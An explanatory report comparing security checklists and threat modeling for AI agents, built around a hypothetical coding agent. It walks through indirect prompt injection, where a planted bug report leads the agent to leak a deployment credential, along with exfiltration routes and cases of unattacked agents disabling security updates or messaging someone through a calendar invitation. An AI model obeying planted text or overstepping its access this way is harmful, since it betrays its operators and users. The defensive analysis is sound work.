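# Security checklists and threat modeling for AI agents: does written guidance keep pace?

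## AI agents and the kinds of security guidance written for them

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out with tools. A chatbot can explain how to fix a software bug, but an agent can open the code, change it, run the tests and publish the result. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers, handle purchasing and maintain computer systems.

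To do such work, an agent needs access to files, accounts and networks, and anyone who gains influence over the agent can use that access. Organizations can address this risk in two main ways. They can follow written guidance, comparing the system with a list of safeguards or known dangers, or they can do threat modeling, which means starting from the system's design and working out what can go wrong, who could cause it and what would stop it. Both practices are older than AI agents, and people disagree about how well they work for agents. Some think the existing catalogs only need to be extended. Others think lists cannot capture the risks of agents, because those risks depend on what each agent can read, reach and do.

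### The agent loop

According to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agent system combines one or more generative AI models with "scaffolding software", through which a model can use tools. Scaffolding is ordinary program code. It typically runs a loop:

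1. The scaffolding assembles a text for the model. The text contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's task, a description of each available tool and often some notes from earlier sessions, which make up the agent's memory.
2. The model, usually a large language model (LLM), writes a continuation. This is either a reply to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to fetch a certain web page.
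3. The scaffolding carries out the request with whatever permissions the agent's accounts hold.
4. The scaffolding adds the result to the text and goes back to step 2, until the model signals that it has finished or the run hits a limit on time or cost.

The model itself only produces text. It affects the outside world through step 3, so the permissions of the agent's accounts largely determine how much damage the agent can do. But every component of an agent widens its attack surface, the points where an attacker can influence a system or take something from it, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five counterparts in the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand.

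The distinctive security problem begins at step 4, because an LLM receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stretch of text. Older software can keep the two separate. A properly written database program, for example, accepts a customer's name as data and won't run it as a command, whatever characters the name contains. A language model has no such barrier. It learned to follow instructions in training, and only its training helps it tell an instruction from a sentence that merely looks like one. Developers can train models to rank their sources, so that the developer's instructions take priority over those on a web page. NIST lists this technique, known as instruction hierarchy, among the novel approaches to agent security. It makes a model less likely to obey instructions on the web page, but the model may still do so.

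### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this weakness by putting instructions into the model's input to make it act against the wishes of the people it is working for. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the end user, who types the instructions in. For instance, a customer might tell a support chatbot to disregard its guidelines, look up internal records and email them out. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is whoever owns or supplies outside information that an agent reads while working. The attacker plants instructions in that information and the agent follows them, so the user may be a victim who never sees the planted text. The paper gives the example of EchoLeak, a mid-2025 exploit against Microsoft's assistant Copilot, in which an email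 containing prepared instructions could make Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit known for its short lists of common software weaknesses, has broadened its definition of prompt injection. The older wording of its *LLM01* entry required an attacker who manipulates the model through crafted inputs, causing it to carry out the attacker's intentions. By 2025, the trade publication SC Media reported, OWASP counted any user prompt that changes the model's behavior in unintended ways. Chhabra and colleagues also include unintentional cases, in which an honest user's badly worded request overrides the system's directives. The narrower definition, which requires an attacker, is more useful for comparing defenses because careless users and attackers call for different safeguards.

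Prompt injection is only one of the novel risks of agents, which NIST sorts into three groups. The first covers attacks through data, such as indirect prompt injection while a model is in use or poisoning of its training data. The second covers models with deliberately hidden backdoors. The third covers threats from the model's own behavior when nobody has tampered with anything. As an example of the third, the Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and disables security updates to avoid restarts.

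### An example: a coding agent

Take a company that maintains a public software package and gives a coding agent the job of reading bug reports, finding the causes, writing fixes and publishing new versions. Three of the things that the agent reads come from outside the company:

- public issues, which are bug reports that anyone can post on the project's page;
- web pages that the agent looks up;
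- the documentation of other people's packages, on which the company's code relies.

The agent can reach two secrets, the company's private source code and a deployment credential (a digital key that lets its holder release software in the company's name). Information can leave through three outlets: web requests, comments on the public issue page, and uploads to the registry from which users download the package.

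Suppose a stranger posts an issue that describes a plausible crash and asks any tool working on it to start by copying a configuration file into a comment, "to help with diagnosis". The agent's job includes reading issues, so it reads this one. If the model treats the request as part of the task, the scaffolding opens the file, which contains the credential, and posts it publicly. The stranger gets the credential without guessing a password or exploiting a programming error, and the agent uses only permissions that the company gave it.

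Three sources, two secrets and three outlets make eighteen routes of this kind, and some are harder to notice than a public comment. A web request can leak a secret even though it looks like reading, because the agent can append the secret to the address it requests, which delivers it to whoever runs the site. An upload can do harm without leaking anything, since a tampered package reaches everyone who installs it.

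Security engineers have a long-standing name for this pattern, the confused deputy, which is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The company is slow to notice because the logs show a trusted agent taking every action, so they look legitimate.

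### Five kinds of guidance

The words "checklist" and "framework" cover documents of very different kinds, and a complaint that fits one of them may miss another entirely.

A control catalog is a numbered list of safeguards, called controls, from which an organization selects. The best-known example is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53. Its 20 families of controls cover areas such as access control, incident response, personnel security and the protection of buildings. FedRAMP's *Full Rev5 Control Reference*, from the program that approves cloud services for the US government, lists 1,014 active controls and enhancements (additions that strengthen a control). A typical control is AC-6, "least privilege", which limits users to the access their assigned tasks require. In the wording FedRAMP reproduces, it also applies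 to "processes acting on behalf of users", which is broad enough to include an AI agent. Many entries have blanks for the organization to fill in. For example, one enhancement of AC-6 calls for a regular review of privileges, and the organization decides how often and for which roles.

Using the catalog takes substantial work. NIST has an organization categorize its systems, select and implement controls, assess whether they work, authorize the systems for operation and then keep monitoring them. For the selection step, NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* supplies ready-made sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. To have followed the catalog, an organization must pass an assessment. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) has assessors determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing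 the desired outcome". That standard is demanding, but assessors measure the outcome against the security requirements for the system. If nobody wrote a requirement about planted instructions, an agent could pass while remaining vulnerable to them.

An organization can also use an overlay, which is a selection of catalog controls tailored to one kind of system, with added guidance. NIST is developing several for AI, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents, under the title *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The term "super intelligence" comes from an executive order of September 29, 2026, which told US departments and agencies to use it, or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". NIST renamed the project on October 20 and left earlier publications unaltered. Giella (2026) reported in December, in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand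 causes confusion among federal agencies*, that some agencies still use "AI". This report also uses "AI", except in titles and quotations.

A process framework describes how an organization should go about managing risk and leaves the choice of safeguards open. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a separate document from the similarly named one for SP 800-53, is the usual example. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

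- govern, which sets policies and responsibilities;
- map, which establishes what the system is for, what it consists of and whom it could affect;
- measure, which tests and tracks the risks;
- manage, which acts on them.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and has no pass mark. It states that its actions "do not constitute a checklist", and users may choose among its categories. One item under "measure" has the organization evaluate and document the security and resilience of its AI system, as identified under "map". For the coding agent, that item would prompt somebody to look at security, but it would be up to them to think of the bug reports. An organization has followed the framework, roughly, when it can show that it has a working process and has achieved the outcomes it chose. NIST is now revising the framework.

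A risk list is much shorter and ranks dangers, with suggested safeguards for each. OWASP publishes a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, developed with more than 100 contributors, and a separate Top 10 for applications built on language models. A development team reads the entries, decides which dangers apply to its product and adopts the safeguards that fit. No assessor is involved, and the team has met the list's requirements once it has considered all ten entries. OWASP presents the agent list as a starting point. The ranking is a judgment about which dangers matter most across many products, and it changes. Meiri's post for the security vendor Akamai, *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (2026), describes how OWASP used data on real incidents to reorder the latest language-model list and moved up "excessive agency", the risk that comes with models that carry out multistep tasks.

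An attack catalog is a structured collection of attack techniques that people have observed or demonstrated. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, maintains one for AI called ATLAS. MITRE (2023) recommends it for assessing threats, reporting new attacks and red teaming, in which an organization's own testers play the attacker. One case in ATLAS is an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system that caused over $77 million in losses. The catalog has since expanded its coverage of agents. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with 16 companies helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies, and that ATLAS now has monthly releases. ATLAS includes mitigations but sets no requirements, so a team uses it well by picking out the techniques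 that could be used against its system and trying them.

The last kind, principles or guidelines, gives broad recommendations in prose. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, with partner agencies from more than a dozen other countries, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. It gives a few pages of advice on each stage of a system's life: design, development, deployment and operation. Readers decide for themselves how to carry out the advice and whether they have done enough. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners arranged their guide for agents by the same four stages. They want organizations to handle agents within their established security frameworks, so they are closer to the side that favors extending what exists. But some of their advice is strict. They say organizations should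 never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out the coding agent described above, or at least its access to the deployment credential.

Of these five kinds, control catalogs (with their overlays) and risk lists are properly checklist-style guidance, because an organization applies them item by item, however its system is designed. Most of the argument about whether checklists suit agents concerns these two kinds.

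### Threat modeling

Threat modeling reverses the order of work. The team begins with its own system and arrives at a list of dangers at the end. A common version, which the security engineer Adam Shostack popularized, consists of four questions:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

For the coding agent, the earlier description of its sources, secrets and outlets answers the first question. Answers to the second include the poisoned bug report. In response to the third, the company might remove the deployment credential from any session that reads public issues, and for the fourth, someone tests whether that worked. Teams use various methods to find the dangers systematically, but the questions stay much the same.

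The case for working this way with agents is that they vary so much. NIST noted in its request for information that not every threat applies to every agent system, and asked how to assess the security of a particular one. An agent that reads only internal files and cannot send anything out poses very different security problems from one that browses the web and publishes software.

The two approaches overlap in practice. The 2023 guidelines tell developers to model the threats to their systems, the "map" function of NIST's framework addresses some of the same issues as the first two questions, and an attack catalog can help answer the second. But threat modeling has no outside standard of completeness. An assessor can compare a company's controls with its baseline and find one missing, but nothing in a threat model shows that the team overlooked a danger. A team that has never heard of indirect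 prompt injection could draw an accurate diagram of the coding agent and still treat the bug reports as harmless text.

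## How a control catalog is applied to an AI agent

A control catalog supplies the outside standard that threat modeling lacks. US federal agencies have to use NIST's catalog, SP 800-53, and many companies follow it because they sell to those agencies or want a standard that auditors recognize. The current version, release 5.2.0, is a minor update that NIST issued on August 27, 2025, adding one control and two enhancements. NIST said the release focused on the security and reliability of software updates and patches, following an executive order on cybersecurity, so it did little for AI agents in particular.

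### From the full catalog to a working set

Every entry has a code. AC-6 is the sixth control in the Access Control family, and AC-6(7) is its seventh enhancement, the regular review of privileges. By FedRAMP's count, the System and Communications Protection family has 139 entries, Access Control has 131 and Personnel Security has 17.

No organization applies all 1,014 controls and enhancements. Each starts from the baseline that matches how much harm a breach of its system could do. *NIST Risk Management Framework SP 800-53 Security Controls* (2022), a blog post that tallied NIST's data, counted 149 controls and enhancements in the low baseline, 287 in the moderate one and 370 in the high one. Those counts should still be about right, since release 5.2.0 did not change the baselines, according to NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a page the agency keeps updating. Roughly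 seven in ten entries lie outside the moderate baseline, and an organization at that level adopts them only if it sees a reason to.

The coding agent would probably rate at least moderate, because a tampered package could harm many users. The company would then tailor the baseline to its own system. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025), a slide presentation by two NIST staff members, lists the usual steps: ruling out controls that don't apply, substituting an equivalent safeguard where the original is impractical, filling in the values the controls leave blank, and adding detail about implementation. For instance, a company whose agent runs entirely in a rented cloud could leave most of the physical controls to the cloud provider.

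An assessor then checks the result using a companion volume, SP 800-53A, which has a procedure for each control. Assessors can examine documents and settings, interview staff and test the mechanisms. Finally, a senior official reads the findings and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Six controls and one poisoned bug report

The table applies six safeguards to the coding agent and to the stranger's request to copy a configuration file into a public comment. The third column describes a competent assessor working from the control's text.

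| Control | What it requires | What would satisfy an assessor | Could the planted request still succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Users, and processes acting for them, get only the access their tasks need | A list of the agent's permissions, each matched to a documented task | Yes, if the same session reads issues and can open the credential |
| Information flow enforcement (AC-4) | The system enforces the organization's rules on where information may go | A written policy, and a test in which the network blocks an unapproved site | Yes, through an approved outlet such as the issue page |
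| Input validation (SI-10) | The system checks the validity of inputs that the organization specifies | A test in which the issue form rejects oversized text and forbidden file types | Yes, because the request is valid text |
| Audit logging (AU-2, AU-3) | The system records chosen types of event, with time, source, outcome and identity | Sample records of the agent's file access, comments and uploads | Yes, though the company can find out afterwards |
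| Configuration management (CM-2, CM-3) | The organization documents the approved setup and controls changes to it | A match between the running software and the record, with approvals for each change | Yes, because the attack changes nothing in the setup |
| Identification of non-human users (IA-2, IA-9) | Processes carry the identity of the user they act for, and specified services have verified identities of their own | A separate account for the agent, with credentials nobody else shares | Yes, because the real agent posts the comment |

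The company could pass a careful assessment of all six controls and still lose its credential. AC-6 is the control that bears most directly on the damage. The agent's documented job is to read bug reports, fix the code and publish new versions. Publishing requires the deployment credential, so the agent's access matches its task and satisfies AC-6. The company could instead split the job between two sessions. The first would read issues and propose a fix, but couldn't open the credential. The second would never see public text, and would publish the fix after someone had reviewed it. Only this second design keeps the credential out of the stranger's reach, but both satisfy AC-6 because it leaves the company to decide where one task ends and another begins.

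The catalog contains the idea behind the safer design. AC-5, separation of duties, divides sensitive work among people so that one person can't abuse it alone. A good security engineer might extend it to agent sessions, but its text is about individuals, so the company would not fail an assessment for leaving agent sessions out.

### Controls that carry over

Anthropic (2026), in its response to NIST's request for information, distinguishes four layers that determine what an agent can do: the model, the tools, the "harness" (its word for scaffolding) and the environment the agent runs in. Existing controls fit the environment and the tools best. For example, a network rule that blocks unknown sites works the same way whether the request comes from a spreadsheet or from a language model that has made a mistake. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), a nonprofit that leading AI developers support,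 likewise thinks conventional controls can govern environments and tools, but it has doubts about applying them to the model and the harness.

So least privilege and identification apply with their wording unchanged. In an annotated outline for the first of its AI overlays, NIST (2026) confirms that least privilege covers AI agents as "non-human identities" and suggests unique, unshared identities for automated components. If the coding agent has its own account, the company can see which actions were the agent's and can cut off that account without locking out an employee. NIST has proposed a separate project on identity and authorization for agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project's use cases include agents that help with coding, testing and release management in software pipelines, which is close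 to the example here.

Other controls, such as logging, work only if somebody reads them with agents in mind. An ordinary log shows that the agent's account posted a comment at a certain time, which looks like routine work. To find the cause, an investigator needs the text that the model had read just before, including the stranger's issue. Anthropic would collect such records in the harness, because every action passes through it. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a filing from the think tank CNAS, adds that thorough records matter because an agent may act differently each time it runs, so investigators can't count on reproducing what happened. The logging control, AU-2, lets the organization choose which events to log, so the company can include the model's input but can also pass without it.

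Configuration management needs a broader definition of configuration. In its outline, NIST adds model architectures, machine-learning libraries and data pipelines to the documented configuration, and warns that minor changes could significantly alter a model's behavior. For the coding agent, the company should also include the standing instructions and tool descriptions, since changing one sentence in them can matter as much as changing code. Outside services are harder to manage because, as Anthropic points out, the operator of a remotely hosted tool can change its behavior after the customer has approved it. The company's own records would not show the change.

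Information flow enforcement would gain the most from reinterpretation. A traditional policy lists the destinations to which a system may send data, and the coding agent's list has to include the public issue page. A better rule for an agent would also depend on where the data came from, so that nothing the agent reads in a private configuration file could go into a public comment. Hayum and colleagues describe one such design, CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, in which ordinary program code records the origin of every value and checks it against a policy before the value reaches a sensitive setting. In their example, an agent has to answer an email from Bob, but text hidden in the email gets it to put an attacker's address in the "to" field. The code blocks the message because the address isn't among the approved contacts. An injected instruction can't override the check because no language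 model takes part in it.

The same filing describes the limits of this approach. People have to write correct and complete policies, and most users won't if it takes manual effort. Free text is also hard to check automatically, because a summary corrupted by an injection may not violate any rule that a program can test. For the coding agent's proposed fixes, a program can check which files changed but has a much harder time judging whether a change is malicious.

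### Assumptions that fail

Some controls rest on assumptions that were sound for older software and are false for agents, and rereading the control doesn't help much.

Input validation depends on a definition of valid input. A date field can reject anything that isn't a date, but a bug report is free text and often includes commands and error messages to describe the bug. The stranger's request has the right length, characters and format. The enhancement SI-10(5) restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, which would work if the company let its agent read only reports by known contributors. But the company uses the agent to handle public bug reports, and this restriction would prevent that.

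NIST's outline for predictive AI shows how easily older security thinking carries over. Under SI-3(8), a control on unauthorized commands, the agency proposes checking inputs for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. The comparison is defensible for predictive AI, because a model that forecasts machine failures from sensor readings doesn't follow instructions in them. It would be a mistake in an overlay for agents, because developers controlled SQL injection mainly by keeping commands separate from data, which a language model can't do. For that reason, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) doubts that anyone can fully remove prompt injections once they are in a system.

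A second assumption is that an authorized action reflects the intent of the account's owner. Access control treats a request as legitimate if it comes from a verified account with the right permission. This was never entirely safe, since employees can abuse their access and criminals can steal passwords, but the assumption usually held. When the coding agent posts the credential, its identity is genuine and its permission is valid, but it is carrying out the stranger's wishes.

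Anthropic finds the same assumption in US agencies' definition of a security incident. The definition comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 and covers events that, "without lawful authority", endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. Anthropic is concerned with agents that no one has attacked. In one of its examples, an agent without email access gets a message to someone by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The user had granted access to the calendar, so the agent arguably had authority. Microsoft made a similar complaint, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a Technology Policy Institute review of the filings.

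The complaint is somewhat overstated. The second part of the act's definition covers violations of security policies and acceptable-use policies, whether or not anyone lacked authority. A company that writes a policy for its agents ("no messages except through approved channels") could treat the calendar trick as an incident under existing law. The company would still have to foresee the trick or word the policy broadly enough to cover it. Anthropic is right that NIST's seven examples of incidents all begin with an attacker.

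The last assumption, that behavior is repeatable, affects the assessment itself. A firewall that blocks a forbidden connection in a test will block the same connection tomorrow, but a language model can respond differently to identical inputs, so one clean test shows little. Suppose a planted request succeeds 1% of the time. An assessor who tries it 50 times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it succeed (0.99 to the 50th power is 0.605). An attacker who can post 300 such requests has a 95% chance that at least one will work. These figures assume independent attempts and a fixed text. A real attacker would revise the text after each failure, which should make success more likely.

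Repairs are also hard to verify. Hayum and colleagues note that developers can patch an ordinary flaw in the lines of code that cause it and test the fix. They can't fix a model's weakness as precisely, and even after retraining, it is hard to confirm that the weakness is gone in every context. An assessor applying a control on flaw remediation can readily verify that the company retrained or replaced the model on schedule, but this doesn't show whether the agent still follows instructions from strangers.

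### What the agent overlays would add

NIST intends to close some of these gaps with overlays, and its August 2025 concept paper proposed five (NIST, 2025). According to Digital Health Insights, the examples for the single-agent overlay include coding assistants, so that overlay would cover the company's coding agent. The agent volume is last in NIST's planned order, and in October 2026 the only overlay text on the NIST project page was the outline for predictive AI. Any description of an agent overlay's contents is therefore partly inferred from that outline.

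Pillitteri and Vassilev present a four-step method for developing an overlay: picking a use case, assessing the risks that AI brings to it, choosing and tailoring controls for those risks, and comparing the result with what organizations already have in place. Their NIST slides list indirect prompt injection and the compromise of connected resources among the risks for a generative AI system. They also work through the example of "model poisoning", in which someone corrupts a model to plant false behavior. They propose eleven existing controls and enhancements against it, including AC-6, CM-2 and SI-10, and leave the list open.

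In the outline, each control has a standard entry that shows whether the moderate baseline already includes it, which stages of the model's life it applies to, and its tailored text. The entry also lists the attacks the control addresses, using their codes from NIST's catalog of attacks on machine learning. Listing the attacks would be an improvement for agents. An assessor reading SI-10 today has no reason to think of planted instructions, but an entry that named the attack would make the omission visible.

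The outline tailors eleven sample controls, six of them outside the moderate baseline, without changing any of their requirements. All eleven get new explanatory text, called discussion. One of them, RA-5 on vulnerability scanning, also gets recommended values for when to scan: at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. If the agent overlay takes the same approach, it will explain how to read AC-6 for an agent without requiring the company to separate the session that reads bug reports from the one that publishes. The sample is only illustrative, though, and the template allows changes to requirements. NIST also asked reviewers to suggest controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

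One of the six additions, SC-7(10), covers preventing exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of data. It may be the most useful entry in the catalog for the coding agent. The outline tailors it to attackers who query a predictive model to extract its training data or inner workings. The agent version would need quite different text, about secrets that leave through web requests, comments and uploads. Another of the six, SA-11(2), has developers do threat modeling. So the catalog already includes the method that people usually contrast with it, but as an optional extra at the moderate level.

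There is little so far on multi-agent systems beyond a short description in NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* of several agents that cooperate under limited human supervision. The filings make it fairly clear which questions an overlay would have to answer. Anthropic asks which permissions an agent should inherit when another agent delegates a task to it, and whether it may pass those permissions on to a third agent. Anthropic also warns against prescribing patterns now, because developers are still trying many designs.

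### Extending the catalogs or building something new

In January 2026 NIST asked the public, among other things, whether existing cybersecurity practices might be unsuitable for agents. Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than 930 organizations and individuals responded. Wallsten and Oh Lam count over 80 substantive comments.

The official summary of the comments is *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Commenters widely agreed that agents pose novel threats and that these threats hold back adoption. They also widely agreed that cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adaptation, though they could still disagree considerably about how much adaptation is enough.

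In Wallsten and Oh Lam's reading, the most common position in the filings is to extend existing guidance. Amazon, Microsoft, the telecom association USTelecom and the research center CSET, among others, want NIST to add agent-specific overlays or profiles to its current publications. The practical case is strong because companies already have staff, software and auditors organized around these documents, and a separate regime for agents would duplicate much of that work. Pillitteri and Vassilev add a technical argument that AI systems are software, and the controls they need will "largely be similar" to those for any other software. As noted earlier, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also favor extending existing guidance.

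Many trade associations add that guidance should be voluntary and not too specific. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, argues that blanket rules could hold back useful agents without meaningfully improving security. TechNet, another industry group, pointed to aviation, where it said regulators set outcomes and left the designs to manufacturers. But aviation regulators can set outcomes because engineers know how to measure whether an aircraft meets them, and Anthropic concedes in its filing that there is no agreed way to measure how much agent security has improved.

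Other filers think extending existing controls will leave gaps. The Frontier Model Forum considers traditional approaches insufficient for the full range of problems and sees significant gaps in guidance on how to give agents access to tools. Cybersecurity Dive reported that BSA, a software association, said "static policy enforcement" is difficult because agents switch between tools, and rule-based controls are difficult because agents are unpredictable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) proposes a technical architecture for overseeing agents while they run, intervening, and reporting incidents.

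The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, argues that a framework that certifies components one at a time will pass a system whose agents each comply but together cause harm. Better wording can't easily meet this objection. Defenders of SP 800-53 can reply that its assessments cover whole systems, including the connections between parts. This is a fair answer when one company runs all the agents, but a weaker one when they belong to different companies, because each assessment covers only one organization's system and no assessor sees how the agents interact.

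Many of the companies that favor voluntary extension sell agents or use them heavily, and Wallsten and Oh Lam observe that several of those calling for standards on agent identity are promoting their own designs, so the filings are not a survey of neutral experts. Still, the two sides are closer than they appear from their slogans. Filers often ask for at least one enforcement layer outside the model, made of ordinary code that gives the same answer every time. Perplexity and CrowdStrike, among others, ask for this because they argue that no one can rely on a model to refuse. SP 800-53 already covers such a layer under AC-4, given a suitable policy, and an overlay could require it now. Extension looks adequate for problems like this, where a control exists but its text doesn't mention agents. It looks inadequate for testing a model that behaves differently from one run to the next, and for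 harm that arises between systems. Those problems need methods that don't yet exist, wherever NIST eventually publishes them.

### What catalogs do well

Control catalogs already include much of the commonly recommended protection, despite the complaints about them. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, filers most often recommended a combination of least privilege, isolation and control of the agent while it runs. SP 800-53 has entries for all three, such as AC-6 on least privilege, SC-39 on process isolation and SI-4 on monitoring, but it leaves out the engineering detail. For example, a company could satisfy SC-39 with either containers or virtual machines. Cognition AI, which makes a coding agent, recommends virtual machines because containers share the core of the host's operating system.

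Catalogs also make security auditable. An outsider can ask for the list of the agent's permissions, compare it with the settings, and record a finding that the company has to answer. Without a fixed list of controls, an auditor has less to hold the company to. Being auditable doesn't establish whether companies that follow the controls suffer fewer breaches.

A government department that wants to rent a coding agent can't inspect every vendor's design, so it relies on a control catalog as a common baseline, and FedRAMP fixes some of the values that vendors would otherwise choose. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect a published NIST standard to become a benchmark in negligence suits and to be included in insurance criteria, which would leave firms little real choice about following a voluntary standard. They worry about the effect on competition, since a standard built around one architecture favors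 the firms that already use it. The effect on security could be good or bad, because contracts would quickly spread weak requirements, such as screening bug reports for commands, as well as strong ones, such as keeping untrusted text away from credentials.

A catalog also makes people attend to dull safeguards. Writing about the tools people connect to agents, Anthropic describes configurations that grant far more access than a task needs, and careless handling of credentials. Both problems predate agents, and long-standing controls address them. If the stranger does get the deployment credential, what happens next depends on how fast the company can revoke it, whether a clean copy of the package exists, and whether anyone is on duty to warn users. SP 800-53 has 40 entries on incident response and 49 on contingency planning, and almost all of them apply to the coding agent unchanged.

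## How threat modeling is applied to an AI agent

SP 800-53 leaves the company to decide which of the coding agent's powers to keep apart, and threat modeling is a way to decide. The team usually begins by drawing a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element: external entities (people and systems outside the team's control), processes, data stores, and the data flows between them. The team then draws lines, called trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust.

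On the coding agent's diagram, the external entities include the strangers who post issues and the owners of the websites the agent visits. The private source code and the deployment credential are in data stores, and the agent itself is a process. In an exercise about an Indian health platform, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has the reader draw a trust boundary between the agent and each tool it calls. This convention is worth copying because if a team draws the agent and its tools as one box, the text a tool returns never crosses a trust boundary, and nobody has a reason to ask who wrote it.

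### STRIDE

STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, gives the team six kinds of threat to look for in the diagram:

- Spoofing is pretending to be someone else. A stranger might post an issue under a name that resembles a maintainer's.
- Tampering is changing data or code without permission, for instance the documentation of a package that the agent consults.
- Repudiation is denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise. If the log records only the agent's account, the company can't show whose request led to a comment.
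- Information disclosure covers leaks, such as the credential appearing on the public issue page.
- Denial of service makes a system unavailable. A flood of very long issues could use up the agent's budget.
- Elevation of privilege is gaining rights that one shouldn't have. A stranger with no access to the project might get the agent to release a version.

The team goes through the diagram element by element and checks each one only for the categories that apply to it. In the usual mapping, all six categories apply to a process, spoofing and repudiation apply to an external entity, and tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to a data flow or data store. Repudiation also applies to a data store that holds logs. The team then rates each threat, often as high, medium or low.

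A careful STRIDE analysis can still miss the poisoned bug report. The report reaches the agent through a data flow, so the analyst checks whether anyone could tamper with it on the way. The connection is encrypted and the report arrives exactly as the stranger wrote it, so the dangerous flow passes the check. To catch the problem, the analyst must already know that text can redirect a language model, and then list "a stranger uses the agent's rights" as elevation of privilege at the agent itself.

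Several authors have therefore adapted STRIDE. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) reinterprets its six categories for machine learning, on the grounds that they were meant for flaws in deterministic software. Tampering now includes contaminating a model's training data, and elevation of privilege includes jailbreaking, which means talking a model out of its restrictions. *ASTRIDE* (2025) keeps the categories and adds threats specific to AI agents. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) argue that adaptation is not enough, because STRIDE treats a system's architecture as static and offers little on behavior that emerges while an agent reasons.

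The critics of STRIDE are partly right. Its categories describe what an attacker achieves, and they cover most results of hijacking an agent, such as leaks and unauthorized releases. But they give an analyst little help in working out how a model's learned behavior could lead to those results. They also don't cover harmful mistakes by an agent that nobody attacked.

In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three threat modeling methods to a company's system that uses language models to read customers' emails and write market reports. They compared the results with OWASP's ten risks for language-model applications, nine of which were relevant. A framework based on STRIDE covered three of the nine and missed prompt injection, although the system processes attachments from outside. The other two methods, ADMIn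 and ThreatFinderAI, each covered four, including prompt injection. All three missed the same five: supply chain vulnerabilities, improper handling of outputs, excessive agency, leakage of the system prompt, and misinformation.

The study covered only one system. The researchers also counted only clear matches, so the scores may be somewhat harsh. Excessive agency is still a bad risk to miss in an analysis of agents. The researchers could see what the methods had missed only because they had a list of risks to compare the results with.

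### MAESTRO

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), a threat modeling method for AI agents. The team assigns each component of its system to one of seven layers, then looks for threats within each layer and across layers. The table applies the layers to the coding agent.

| Layer | In the coding agent | What could go wrong |
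|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model | The model follows instructions in a bug report |
| 2. Data operations | Issues, documentation, the agent's memory | Someone gets a false note into the memory |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The scaffolding and its loop | The loop repeats a failing task until the money runs out |
| 4. Deployment infrastructure | The container, network and accounts | A network rule allows requests to any site |
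| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs and alerts | The logs omit the text that the model had read |
| 6. Security and compliance | Permission and release rules | An exception to the approval rule is too broad |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Outside tools, the package registry, other agents | The operator of a remote tool changes how it works |

Working through the layers makes a team look at parts that a simple diagram tends to omit, such as the monitoring. The layers don't by themselves reveal the credential theft, in which the attack enters as data at layer 2, redirects the model at layer 1, uses a tool call at layer 3 and leaves through layer 7. Chu (2026) uses a different set of seven layers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and similarly notes that an attack on an agent can consist entirely of authorized actions that do harm only in combination.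 The coding agent is allowed to open a configuration file and to post a comment, so an analyst who examines each action alone will approve both.

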